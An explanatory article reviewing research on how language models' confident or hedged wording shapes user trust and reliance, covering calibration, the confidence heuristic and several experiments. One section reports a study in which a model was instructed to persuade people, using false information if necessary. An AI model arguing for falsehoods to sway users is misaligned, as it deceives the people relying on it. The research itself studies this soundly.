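# How language models express certainty and doubt, and what it does to user trust

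## What is an epistemic posture, and how does it differ from accuracy?

The wording of an answer from a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, conveys how sure the reader should be and whether the question is settled. Epistemic posture is this stance toward uncertainty, whereas accuracy is whether the answer is right. A model that names Nouakchott as the capital of Mauritania is correct whether it opens with "definitely" or "maybe". Two models with the same share of right answers can therefore differ widely in posture, and a developer can change a model's posture without changing its accuracy. Posture matters because people use wording to decide which answers to believe and which to check.

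### Two axes

Posture varies along two axes. The first, from assertive to hedged, is how much certainty the wording conveys. The second, from decisive to exploratory, is whether the answer gives one course or includes questions and leaves several options open.

Suppose a ten-year-old boiler breaks down for the first time. The repair costs £400 and a new boiler £2,500, and the owner asks a chatbot whether to repair or replace it. The four answers below give the same facts and the same recommendation.

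| | Decisive | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| **Assertive** | "Repair it. After one breakdown in ten years, £400 is clearly better value than £2,500 for a new boiler." | "After one breakdown in ten years, a £400 repair is clearly better value than £2,500 for a new boiler, so repair is the better choice on these figures. How long do you plan to stay in the house?" |
| **Hedged** | "I'd probably repair it. After one breakdown in ten years, £400 seems better value than £2,500 for a new boiler, though I'm not certain." | "After one breakdown in ten years, a £400 repair may be better value than £2,500 for a new boiler, so repair is perhaps the better choice on these figures. How long do you plan to stay in the house?" |

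If the repaired boiler fails again in a month, all four answers were equally bad advice.

An answer can be both assertive and exploratory without contradicting itself. A heating engineer can be certain that a boiler repair is worthwhile and still ask about the owner's plans, because the missing information concerns the owner and not the boiler. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that can supply both names may be certain of each, but giving only one assumes a film that the user may not have meant. A model that learned only about the 2016 film in training can't offer the other answer, although the question is just as ambiguous. The paper therefore treats answering, asking for clarification and abstaining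 as separate choices, and bases the right choice on which answers the particular model can produce.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that the two axes can diverge in practice, since being able to detect an open question evidently did not make the models they tested exploratory. They gave ten models, none newer than the GPT-4.1 generation, 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models classified the ambiguous ones correctly, often in 60 to 80% of cases. When just given the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of them and hardly ever asked a question in return.

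An answer can be exploratory without asking a question. In an experiment in *Act or Clarify?* (2026), people imagined a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. They could choose to ask a question back, list every drink or name a few. When the menu was long, they chose to name a few drinks more often if they could guess the customer's taste. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a similar option for models, which is to give several interpretations of the request in a single reply, with an answer to each.

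The technical literature often uses "decisiveness" to mean how assertive or hedged an answer sounds, rather than whether it leaves options open. For instance, *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a "Decisiveness Prompt" to score "linguistic assertiveness" from 0 to 1.

### Hedges and their neighbours

A hedge is wording that lowers the certainty an answer conveys, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". A strengthener, such as "definitely" or "I'm 100% certain", raises it. A plain statement ("It's Nouakchott") contains neither. Linguists call hedges and strengtheners epistemic markers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 76 strengtheners and 105 hedges, which it calls weakeners, in the output of nine models from 2023.

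Readers do not treat a plain statement as a neutral midpoint. When Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of answers to hard trivia questions, the participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on strengtheners. Experiments also label tones differently. The "neutral" tone in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) uses words such as "likely" and "suggests", which most readers would call mild hedges.

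Hedges differ in whose doubt they express. "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" is a first-person hedge, while "It's not clear, but it seems like" is impersonal and places the doubt in the subject matter. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared the two forms in *I'm Not Sure, But* and found a reliable drop in agreement with the system only for the first-person hedge.

A hedged statement such as "The boiler is probably worth repairing" still makes a claim, which can turn out right or wrong and which the owner can act on. A refusal such as "I can't advise on heating equipment" makes no claim about the boiler. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, illustrate the difference with a doctor reading a model's clinical note. If the note puts 60% on one condition and mentions two others, the doctor can weigh these possibilities, whereas an abstention provides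 neither candidate diagnoses nor their likelihoods. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, also separate hedges from refusals in their measurements. They instructed annotators to give refusals a confidence of 0 and excluded refusals when calculating how well the models' hedges matched their accuracy.

A boilerplate disclaimer, such as "I am an AI and can make mistakes; please consult a qualified engineer", appears under sound and shaky answers alike, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart. It can also follow an answer that is assertive throughout. A vague answer avoids error by claiming very little. "It depends on the boiler's condition and your budget" is almost certainly true and contains no hedging, but it doesn't tell the owner what to do.

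### Trust and reliance

Trust is what users believe about a system's competence and honesty, and researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is whether users accept, check or reject an answer. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones.

People's trust in a system often differs from their reliance on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it. Someone without heating in January may follow advice she doubts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people can tell good advice from bad. According to *Trust Hinders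 Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers have used the number of times people follow an AI's predictions to measure both well-calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although the concepts differ.

Whether a rise in trust is good depends on how trustworthy the system is. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) states that trust in excess of trustworthiness leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it leads to disuse. Suppose a model gets 90% of boiler questions right but only 40% of tax questions. New wording that persuades a user to accept more of its answers on both subjects will help her with her boiler, where most of the additional answers she accepts are right, but harm her with her tax return, where most are wrong. A survey that measures only whether trust rose cannot distinguish these outcomes.

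The same paper calls trust warranted only when it results from trustworthiness, so that changing how trustworthy the system is could change how much people trust it. Someone who believes a model because it sounds sure therefore has unwarranted trust, even if the model is excellent, because she would have believed a bad model with the same tone.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a forecaster gives 40% to many events and 40% of them happen, the forecasts are calibrated at that level. A common summary of the failures is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting them by the size of the group:

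ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It attaches 90% confidence to 60 of them, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 60% confidence to the other 40, of which 24 (60%) are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, and its overall accuracy is 69%. Suppose a second model gives the same answers but attaches 69% confidence to every one. Its accuracy is the same and its calibration error is zero, but its confidence figures can't help a user decide which answers to check. Tao and colleagues therefore separately report discriminability, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

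Most answers give no percentages, so readers infer the model's confidence from its wording. Linguistic calibration is the calibration of that inferred confidence. Band and colleagues define it through the reader's own forecast. After reading the model's text, a person assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, perhaps 20% to one condition and 80% to another. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the answers turn out to be correct as often as those probabilities predict. Calibration in this sense depends on the reader as well as the text, because another reader may take a different probability from the same phrase. Zhou and colleagues saw such disagreement over markers that fall between hedges and strengtheners, which some participants relied on and others did not.

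Internal confidence is a model's own probability for an answer, as opposed to the confidence that its wording conveys. Researchers have to estimate it, and they can do so by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens (the words and word fragments it generates), training a probe on its internal activations, or asking it the same question many times and measuring how much its answers agree. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, use repeated answers. They take a sentence from one response, sample more responses to the same question, and calculate the share that don't contradict the sentence. If 5 of 20 responses contradict it, internal confidence is 0.75.

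A model's wording can match its internal confidence, its accuracy, or neither. If a model names the wrong capital in 20 samples out of 20 and adds "definitely", its wording matches its internal confidence, but its answer is wrong. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical essay, is about the reverse failure. A model's internal probabilities may track its accuracy perfectly while every response reads "The answer is X", so the calibration doesn't help someone who sees only the text.

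### How an experiment holds accuracy fixed

In ordinary use, posture and accuracy are hard to separate. If a model hedges more on hard questions, its hedged answers will contain more errors, and users who distrust them may be reacting to the errors rather than to the hedging. An experimenter can isolate the effect of wording by deciding in advance which answers are right and then assigning the wording at random.

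Kim and colleagues varied hedging independently of accuracy. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants also saw answers from a fictional search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that four answers were right and four wrong. In the two groups that saw hedges, a randomly chosen half of the answers opened with a hedge, but their content was otherwise identical. So any consistent difference in how people treated hedged and unhedged answers must come from the hedge. *Critical or Compliant?* likewise assigns a hedged, neutral or confident tone independently of whether an explanation contains an error, and checks that changing the tone did not change the explanation's length.

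Researchers can do the same for exploratory answers. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, used prewritten versions of each answer's possible paragraphs. Some versions met a fixed user requirement and others broke it, so the faults did not depend on what a live model produced.

With this control, the experiment measures how wording affects readers, but it will tend to understate how much a well-placed hedge could help them. A search engine that is wrong half the time is a poor stand-in for a good one, and a randomly placed hedge gives no information about which answers are wrong. To measure the benefit of well-placed hedges, an experimenter has to tie the wording to correctness, as Zhou and colleagues did in a separate test that paired strengtheners with right answers and hedges with wrong ones.

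Most of these experiments follow the judge-advisor design, in which a person (the judge) sees advice and then gives a final answer. In many versions, the judge also answers before seeing the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for this initial answer and 4 showed the advice at once, with some doing both. An initial answer lets researchers see whether the advice changed the judge's mind. If a judge estimates a distance at 100 km, sees advice of 200 km and settles on 150 km, the weight of advice is (150 − 100) ÷ (200 − 100), or 0.5.

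Kim and colleagues showed participants the system's advice before they answered, because few lay people could have answered the chosen questions unaided. They measured how often participants agreed with the system, which has to be compared with a baseline because people may reach the same answer on their own. Participants who saw unhedged answers agreed with the system in an estimated 80.9% of cases. Those who never saw the system gave the answer it would have given in 58.4% of cases. The difference between these figures is a better measure of reliance than the 80.9% alone.

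### Preference training

A deployed model's posture comes partly from its training. A base model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing, and developers then usually fine-tune it on examples of good responses. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores answers accordingly. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Because the reward model scores the whole answer, including its tone, the language model can pick up a posture that the people comparing answers prefer, even where it makes the answers no more accurate. Zhou and colleagues found a reward model that gave lower scores to hedging.

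## Why do people take confidence as a sign of knowledge?

People who ask for advice usually can't check what the adviser knows, so they go by how sure the adviser sounds. They assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Research on it began with human advisers, long before people took advice from language models.

The term "confidence heuristic" comes from Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. In three experiments, college students saw two fictional financial advisers' estimates of the chance that each of a series of stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. According to Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, the overconfident adviser always leaned the same way as the moderate one but added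 15 percentage points, so a forecast of 65% became 80%. Both were therefore right about the direction of the same 18 stocks out of 24. The students still tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a press release that preceded the published paper, reports that two thirds would have hired that adviser. Confidence also affected how knowledgeable the students thought each adviser was and, in the third experiment, how many correct calls they thought each had made.

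The students may not have been relying on tone alone. Suppose that stocks of a certain kind rise 65 times in 100. A forecast of 80% is closer to the outcome than a forecast of 65% every time the stock rises, so the overconfident adviser looks better on 65 stocks and worse on only 35. The average squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, favours the moderate adviser:

Moderate: 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65² ≈ 0.23

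Overconfident: 0.65 × 0.20² + 0.35 × 0.80² = 0.25

The overconfident adviser does better on most individual stocks, so someone who follows the results one at a time doesn't see the harm from exaggeration, which appears only in the average. Sah and colleagues suggest this as one reason why Price and Stone's students still preferred the overconfident adviser even though they saw how the stocks turned out.

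### When confidence is informative

It is reasonable to trust a confident speaker if people who sound sure are penalised when they turn out to be wrong. Suppose a heating engineer gains £100 of business by saying "definitely" instead of "probably", but loses £900 of future business if a "definitely" proves wrong. Saying "definitely" pays only if the chance of error is below 100 ÷ 900, or about 11%, so a customer who knows this can infer that an engineer who says it is at least 89% sure. If there is no penalty, the engineer gains by saying "definitely" every time, and the customer learns nothing from the word. Economists call claims that cost nothing to make "cheap talk".

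In many of the earlier experiments that Sah and colleagues reviewed, advisers expressed the confidence they felt, and they tended to be more confident when they were more accurate. In one series, advisers earned money when the person they advised got the answer right, and both sides knew it. Participants in those experiments who followed the more confident adviser may simply have been making good use of the information. Many professional advisers, however, earn their fee when a client follows their advice, whether or not it is accurate.

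A chatbot has no fee or reputation of its own at stake in a conversation, so "definitely" in its answer is informative only if training has tied such words to accuracy. Readers who are used to relying on the confidence of engineers and doctors may mistakenly assume that a chatbot also faces a penalty for being wrong.

### What happens when errors come to light

People do not seem to judge speakers by confidence alone. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney and colleagues, 2007) tested this with hypothetical eyewitness testimony. According to Sah and colleagues' summary, an exposed error greatly damaged the credibility of a confident witness but did much less harm to that of a witness who had sounded unsure. Tenney's group later proposed that listeners presume a speaker is well calibrated until they see evidence to the contrary. On this account, the confidence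 heuristic is a starting assumption that people can revise.

Price and Stone's result and Tenney's seem to conflict, and Sah and colleagues set out to explain why. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After making a first estimate, each participant received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, such as "Your advisor is 65% confident that the person's weight is between 90–99 lbs". Participants could then revise their estimate. Confident advisers averaged 95% confidence and hesitant ones 30%. Within each group, some advisers were right on all of the first five photographs and the others were wrong on all of them, by 20 to 40 pounds. Participants learned the true weight after each of these five. In this task, an adviser can be right but unsure, which is hard to arrange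 when the only possible answers are "up" and "down".

When participants could see the truth, they rated accurate advisers as more credible if they had been confident (4.00 on average) than if they had been hesitant (3.67), but inaccurate advisers as less credible if they had been confident (2.23, against 2.84 for the hesitant). Confidence had no significant effect on how far participants moved their estimates toward the advice. This movement, measured as the weight of advice, was 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones.

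A second experiment, with 377 people and five photographs, varied whether participants could find out how accurate their adviser was. Some were told for free after each photograph, and their results largely matched those of the first experiment. Those who never found out could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones and rated the accuracy of both at 3.2. They followed confident advisers more closely than hesitant ones, with a weight of advice of 0.93 compared with 0.60. They rated a confident, accurate adviser as less credible (3.54) than did participants who had learned that the adviser was accurate (4.41), but they moved their estimates just as far towards the advice.

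A third group could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph, when a participant could earn at most two. Out of five opportunities, people with a hesitant adviser bought it 1.58 times on average, and people with a confident adviser only 0.63 times. Whether the adviser was right made no difference to how often they bought. Misplaced confidence therefore made participants follow wrong advice more closely and also made them less likely to discover that it was wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction is in much the same position, because checking the answer is possible but takes effort.

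Feedback could explain why the two sets of results differ. Price and Stone showed their students how the stocks turned out, but the students made no estimates of their own and apparently had no money at stake, so they had less reason to keep track. The exaggeration was also only 15 points, while the confident and hesitant advisers in the weight-guessing task were 65 points apart. Sah and colleagues suggest that people may miss moderate overconfidence but notice extreme overconfidence. Their advisers stated confidence as percentages, so the results don't show how people would have responded to words like "probably" or "definitely".

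Some listeners do not equate more confidence with more expertise, even without a track record to go by. An adviser who gives a stock a 65% chance may be describing an unpredictable market correctly, and one who claims 95% may not have understood how unpredictable it is. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that people who tend to think reflectively rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when the situation was highly certain. Enjoying effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, does not seem to be enough, though. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students with more of this trait were more drawn to the overconfident adviser.

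### How people judge a machine's confidence

People judge machines in much the same way. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found that users considered an AI system more useful when it stated high confidence, and that low or miscalibrated confidence led them to reject even accurate suggestions. People also attribute confidence to machines that have expressed none.

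Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, studied how people judge another agent's confidence in seven preregistered experiments with between 52 and 113 participants each. In the first, participants watched an agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The agent did not express its confidence in words or numbers. Participants rated it as more confident when it responded quickly and when it chose correctly (55, against 45 for errors). A more visible pattern also raised the ratings, but only when the agent chose correctly. People's confidence in their own answers follows a similar pattern, since they tend to be surest when they answer an easy question correctly and to notice when they get one wrong.

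These cues can be misleading in a chatbot. A person who answers at once usually finds the question easy, but the speed of a chatbot's reply also depends on the size of the model and the load on the servers, so a fast answer may be no more reliable than a slow one.

Participants also attributed more confidence to an agent when it was labelled a robot. They saw some choices attributed to another person and others to a robot, with the accuracy and timing of both drawn from the same human records. On average, they rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46. The gap persisted when the agents had no pictures and the machine was called "a computer algorithm" (57 against 48). It was smaller when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger or smaller population (63 against 59), and there was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

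Colombatto and Fleming suspected that when people expect a machine to be accurate at a task, they infer that it is confident. They tested this by showing participants two algorithms, one of which was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both algorithms were then right 65% of the time, and participants rated how confident each one seemed without being told which answers were right. The average confidence rating was 59 for the algorithm that had been more accurate earlier and 55 for the other. The difference is modest, but because the experimenters created the expectation themselves, it shows that a belief about accuracy can cause people to see more confidence in identical behaviour.

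In a separate experiment, participants made the choice themselves, saw advice, and could then change their answer. When the advice conflicted with their answer, they switched more often if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a person, although both were equally accurate. The experiment did not measure how confident the adviser seemed, so it can't show that presumed confidence caused the switching. Participants might have deferred to the algorithm just because they expected it to be right.

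These agents were robots and algorithms that made choices without using words, and a chatbot's fluent prose could strengthen or weaken the effect. Still, the results suggest one reason readers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment relied on plain statements about as often as on statements with strengtheners. If people expect a machine to be confident, an answer without a hedge confirms that expectation.

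The way a chatbot talks can make people believe it more, even when it expresses no more certainty. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, varied how conversational a chatbot was. According to a Penn State news release, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), the researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a prepared set and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Those who used the more conversational version were more likely to find the information credible. Sundar attributes this to conversational replies seeming tailored to the user's question.

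Some participants could also click a button to check the answer, and nearly half of them did. Trust fell only among those who clicked; a small warning icon did not reduce it by itself. Part of this effect may come from who chose to click, since people who already doubted the ginger claim had more reason to check it. The release reports no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much a conversational manner matters compared with other factors, such as the content of the claim.

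### Whether users learn from a bad record

People who use the same chatbot every day might learn how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using conversations instead of one-line advice. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that average accuracy was close to 50%. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer afterwards.

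The adviser was a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments) told to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer. On the first four questions, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and in some experiments a mixed one was right half the time. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the participant. The share of participants who switched to its answer on this question shows how much influence it still had after its earlier record.

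| Experiment and fifth question | After each answer | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Told the right answer | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | Told nothing | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant right and confident | Told the right answer | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: participant right and confident | Told nothing | 38% | – | 48% |

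In the first experiment, participants learned from the unhelpful assistant's mistakes. When it disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 56% of the time on the first question and 35% on the fourth. On the fifth, they switched 61% of the time, even though they knew it had been wrong four times in a row. The rise may be due to the choice of questions rather than renewed trust. The researchers had chosen the first four from those each participant felt surest about and the fifth from those the participant felt least sure about. Average confidence in the original answer was 91% on the first four and 21% on the fifth. People that unsure would often have switched anyway, and Jones and colleagues put the share who would have done so by chance at 40%.

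This explanation could not apply in the third experiment, because the fifth question was one that the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence. With feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded only 21%, which was not significantly above chance. An assistant's bad record therefore protects people reasonably well on matters they know, but the first experiment suggests that it protects them much less on matters they don't know, where they are more likely to ask for help.

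Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference in either experiment. The difference in the last row between 48% for the unhelpful assistant and 38% for the helpful one could be due to chance. Participants still often resisted false claims on questions they felt sure about. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, the assistant won 81% of its early disagreements when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. But this resistance did not make participants rely on the assistant less later. Without confirmation that they had been right to disagree, they had little reason to count the disagreement against the assistant.

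Participants' ratings of the assistant also differed from their behavior. In the second experiment, they rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale) but followed both to the same extent. The weight-guessers who never learned the truth had similarly given guarded ratings but readily complied. A survey that asks chatbot users how reliable they find the system may therefore overstate how careful they are with its answers.

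Because the assistant was told to persuade people, using false information if necessary, these figures are a poor estimate of how often an ordinary chatbot misleads people. The researchers also didn't vary how confident the assistant sounded, so the experiments don't show how much of its influence came from an assertive tone. They do show that the arguments it made in conversation mattered. In the third experiment, 17% of participants who saw only the assistant's answer, without any argument, switched to it on the fifth question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

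People discounted a bad adviser mainly when someone told them the right answers, both in the weight-guessing task and in these conversations. In an experiment with 5,151 people, the effects of an AI's wording also vanished after feedback. People rarely get such feedback outside the laboratory. They mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, and the outcomes of dietary or career advice may take years to appear and have many other causes.

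The fourth experiment compared language models with people as persuaders, and gave every participant feedback. GPT-5 replaced the older model, and other participants played the human advisers. On the first question, before either had a record, the model won 83% of its disagreements and the human advisers won 50%. The model won 90% after four correct answers, which was not a significant rise, but only 55% after two right and two wrong. Human advisers gained almost nothing from a good record, winning 51% after four correct answers and 45% after a mixed record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in the model starts high and is mostly lost rather than earned, though a later comparison that balanced true and false claims did find a gain, from 74% to 90%.

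## Does confident wording change trust when the answer is the same?

Confident wording affects what people do with an answer, but the size of the effect depends on what other information they have. When they can see only the wording, it largely determines whether they accept the answer. When they can read the whole answer and look things up, a hedge lowers acceptance by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points. Ratings of trust change less than behaviour does, and in several experiments they hardly changed.

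### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim and colleagues ran the clearest test. They added hedges to a fictional search engine's answers by replacing only the opening "Yes" or "No". In half of the answers, one group of 92 people saw a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure") and another group of 94 saw an impersonal one ("It's not clear"). A third group of 104 saw no hedges, and a fourth group of 114 worked without the search engine. All four groups could use the web.

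| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the system's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Confidence in own final answer (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
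| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57* |

*Significantly different from the group that saw no hedges.

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the system's answers from 80.9% to 74.8%. Agreement was 58.4% in the group without AI, so the hedges removed about a quarter of the system's influence (6.1 of 22.5 points). The hedges also made people less confident in the system's answers and less willing to use it, but did not significantly change how competent and honest people believed it to be. One participant called the system "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it".

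People's accuracy rose by 9 points when the system used first-person hedges, but the system was wrong on half the questions, so almost any reason to doubt it would have helped. On the questions it got wrong, people who saw no hedges answered only 33.0% correctly, compared with 64.7% for people who worked without the system. In an exploratory analysis, first-person hedges raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the system's answer was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the answer was right.

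If these estimates held for a more accurate system, a randomly placed first-person hedge would gain 8.4 points on a wrong answer and lose 3 on a right one. It would therefore help overall only if the system were right less than about 74% of the time (8.4 ÷ 11.4). Impersonal hedges gained 15.2 points on wrong answers and lost 11.7 on right ones, so they would break even at about 57%. A system that is right 90% of the time would therefore serve people better without random hedges. However, UC Irvine (2025) reports that Steyvers and colleagues found that hedges that follow the model's actual uncertainty can help people judge accuracy.

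Other kinds of warning can have the same drawback. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images. Researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some set-ups, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after deciding poorly whether to rely on the advice.

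The two hedged groups differed significantly in their willingness to use the system, but not in agreement or accuracy, so the table doesn't show that first-person hedges work and impersonal ones don't. When hedged and unhedged answers are compared within each group, impersonal hedges had if anything the larger effect. Agreement in the impersonal group was 84.7% for unhedged answers and 70.9% for hedged ones, a significant drop. In the first-person group it was 79.5% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

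One explanation is that a first-person hedge makes people warier of the whole system, while an impersonal hedge makes them warier of one answer. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group got the question right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group did almost the same as people who saw no hedges. Participants' own explanations are consistent with this. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the doubt to the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, where more people blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the evidence for it comes from small groups.

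Hedges also prompted some people to check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. Participants in the impersonal group spent 2.23 minutes on a question when the answer was hedged and 1.84 minutes when it wasn't.

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes the main comparisons more credible. They excluded 252 of 656 completed responses under rules they had set beforehand, and the results come from only eight questions.

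### When people see only the opening words

Wording has a far larger effect when people can't see the answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, showed participants a trivia question and the opening of a reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but never the answer. Participants could either rely on the system, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up later, for no points. Their pay did not depend on the score. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants.

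In one experiment, every participant interacted with two systems. The assertive system used strengtheners and moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's", while the doubtful system used hedges and the same moderate phrases. Participants relied on a system 95.2% of the time when it used a strengthener and 9.6% of the time when it used a hedge. This gap shows how people read the phrases, but it overstates their effect in a normal conversation, where a reader can also judge the answer.

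Participants relied on moderate phrases more often when the doubtful system used them (57.4% of the time) than when the assertive system did (52.4%). (The paper's text gives 54% and 49%, which is the same gap.) For "I'm pretty sure it's", the difference was 20%. Yet participants rated the doubtful system less competent, at 2.45 out of 5 compared with 3.35 for the assertive one, and fewer were willing to work with it again (39.8% compared with 74%).

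How confident a phrase sounds therefore depends on what else the system says. "I'm pretty sure" is the most confident phrase a doubtful system uses, but it sounds hesitant coming from a system that often says "I'm certain." A developer who makes a model hedge more often may also change how people read the sentences it doesn't hedge. Whether people will trust those sentences more or less is hard to predict, because the first-person hedges in Kim and colleagues' study seem to have lowered acceptance of unhedged answers too. Participants earned no points for picking out a system's best answers, which may be why they also doubted the unhedged ones.

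Participants also relied on answers more often in mathematics than in law. They relied on answers with strengtheners 90.1% of the time in mathematics and 83.3% in law, and on answers with hedges 14.6% of the time in mathematics and 7.3% in law. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because people still think of computers as good at calculation.

Adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by only 1.7 points on average, although it made the system seem much warmer. The paper also reports that people relied 30% more on systems they perceived as more competent. That figure is a correlation, because it comes from grouping participants by how they rated the system that used greetings. People inclined to rely on the system may also have been inclined to rate it highly.

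In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) used a similar task to test whether phrases have the same effect in other languages. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, so the researchers could compare the same person's behaviour in both.

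Participants relied more on Japanese phrases than on English ones at every level of certainty, including hedges. They relied somewhat less on German strengtheners than on English ones, and treated French phrases much like their English equivalents. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a hedge in Japanese may signal politeness or habit more than doubt. A developer who translates a model's hedges word for word can't assume they will make Japanese readers as cautious as English readers.

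The paper also estimates an "overreliance risk" by multiplying how often people relied on strengtheners by how often a model's strengtheners accompanied wrong answers. For GPT-4o this gives:

English: 66.3% × 11.3% ≈ 7.5%

Japanese: 78.9% × 14.9% ≈ 11.7%

These are calculations, and nobody observed people accepting the wrong answers. The error rates come from multiple-choice exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. The result applies only to answers that contain a strengthener, and most of GPT-4o's phrases in Japanese were hedges.

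Reliance on English strengtheners was 66% among these bilinguals, compared with 95% in *REL-A.I*. The experiments used different phrases and participants, so comparisons within each experiment are more informative than the percentages themselves.

### Whether moderate confidence does best

In the trivia games, people always relied more on answers with more confident wording. But in *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025), medium uncertainty expressed in plain text did better than both high and low uncertainty on every measure, whether or not the system was accurate.

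The tasks could account for the difference. Someone deciding whether to bet on an unseen answer has good reason to prefer "I'm certain" to "I'm pretty sure", but someone who can see the advice can also judge whether so much certainty is plausible, as Palmeira and Heath's more reflective participants seem to have done with financial advisers. The screenshots that illustrate Xu and colleagues' project come from Codenames, a word-association game in which guesses are rarely certain, so moderate confidence may have suited the task.

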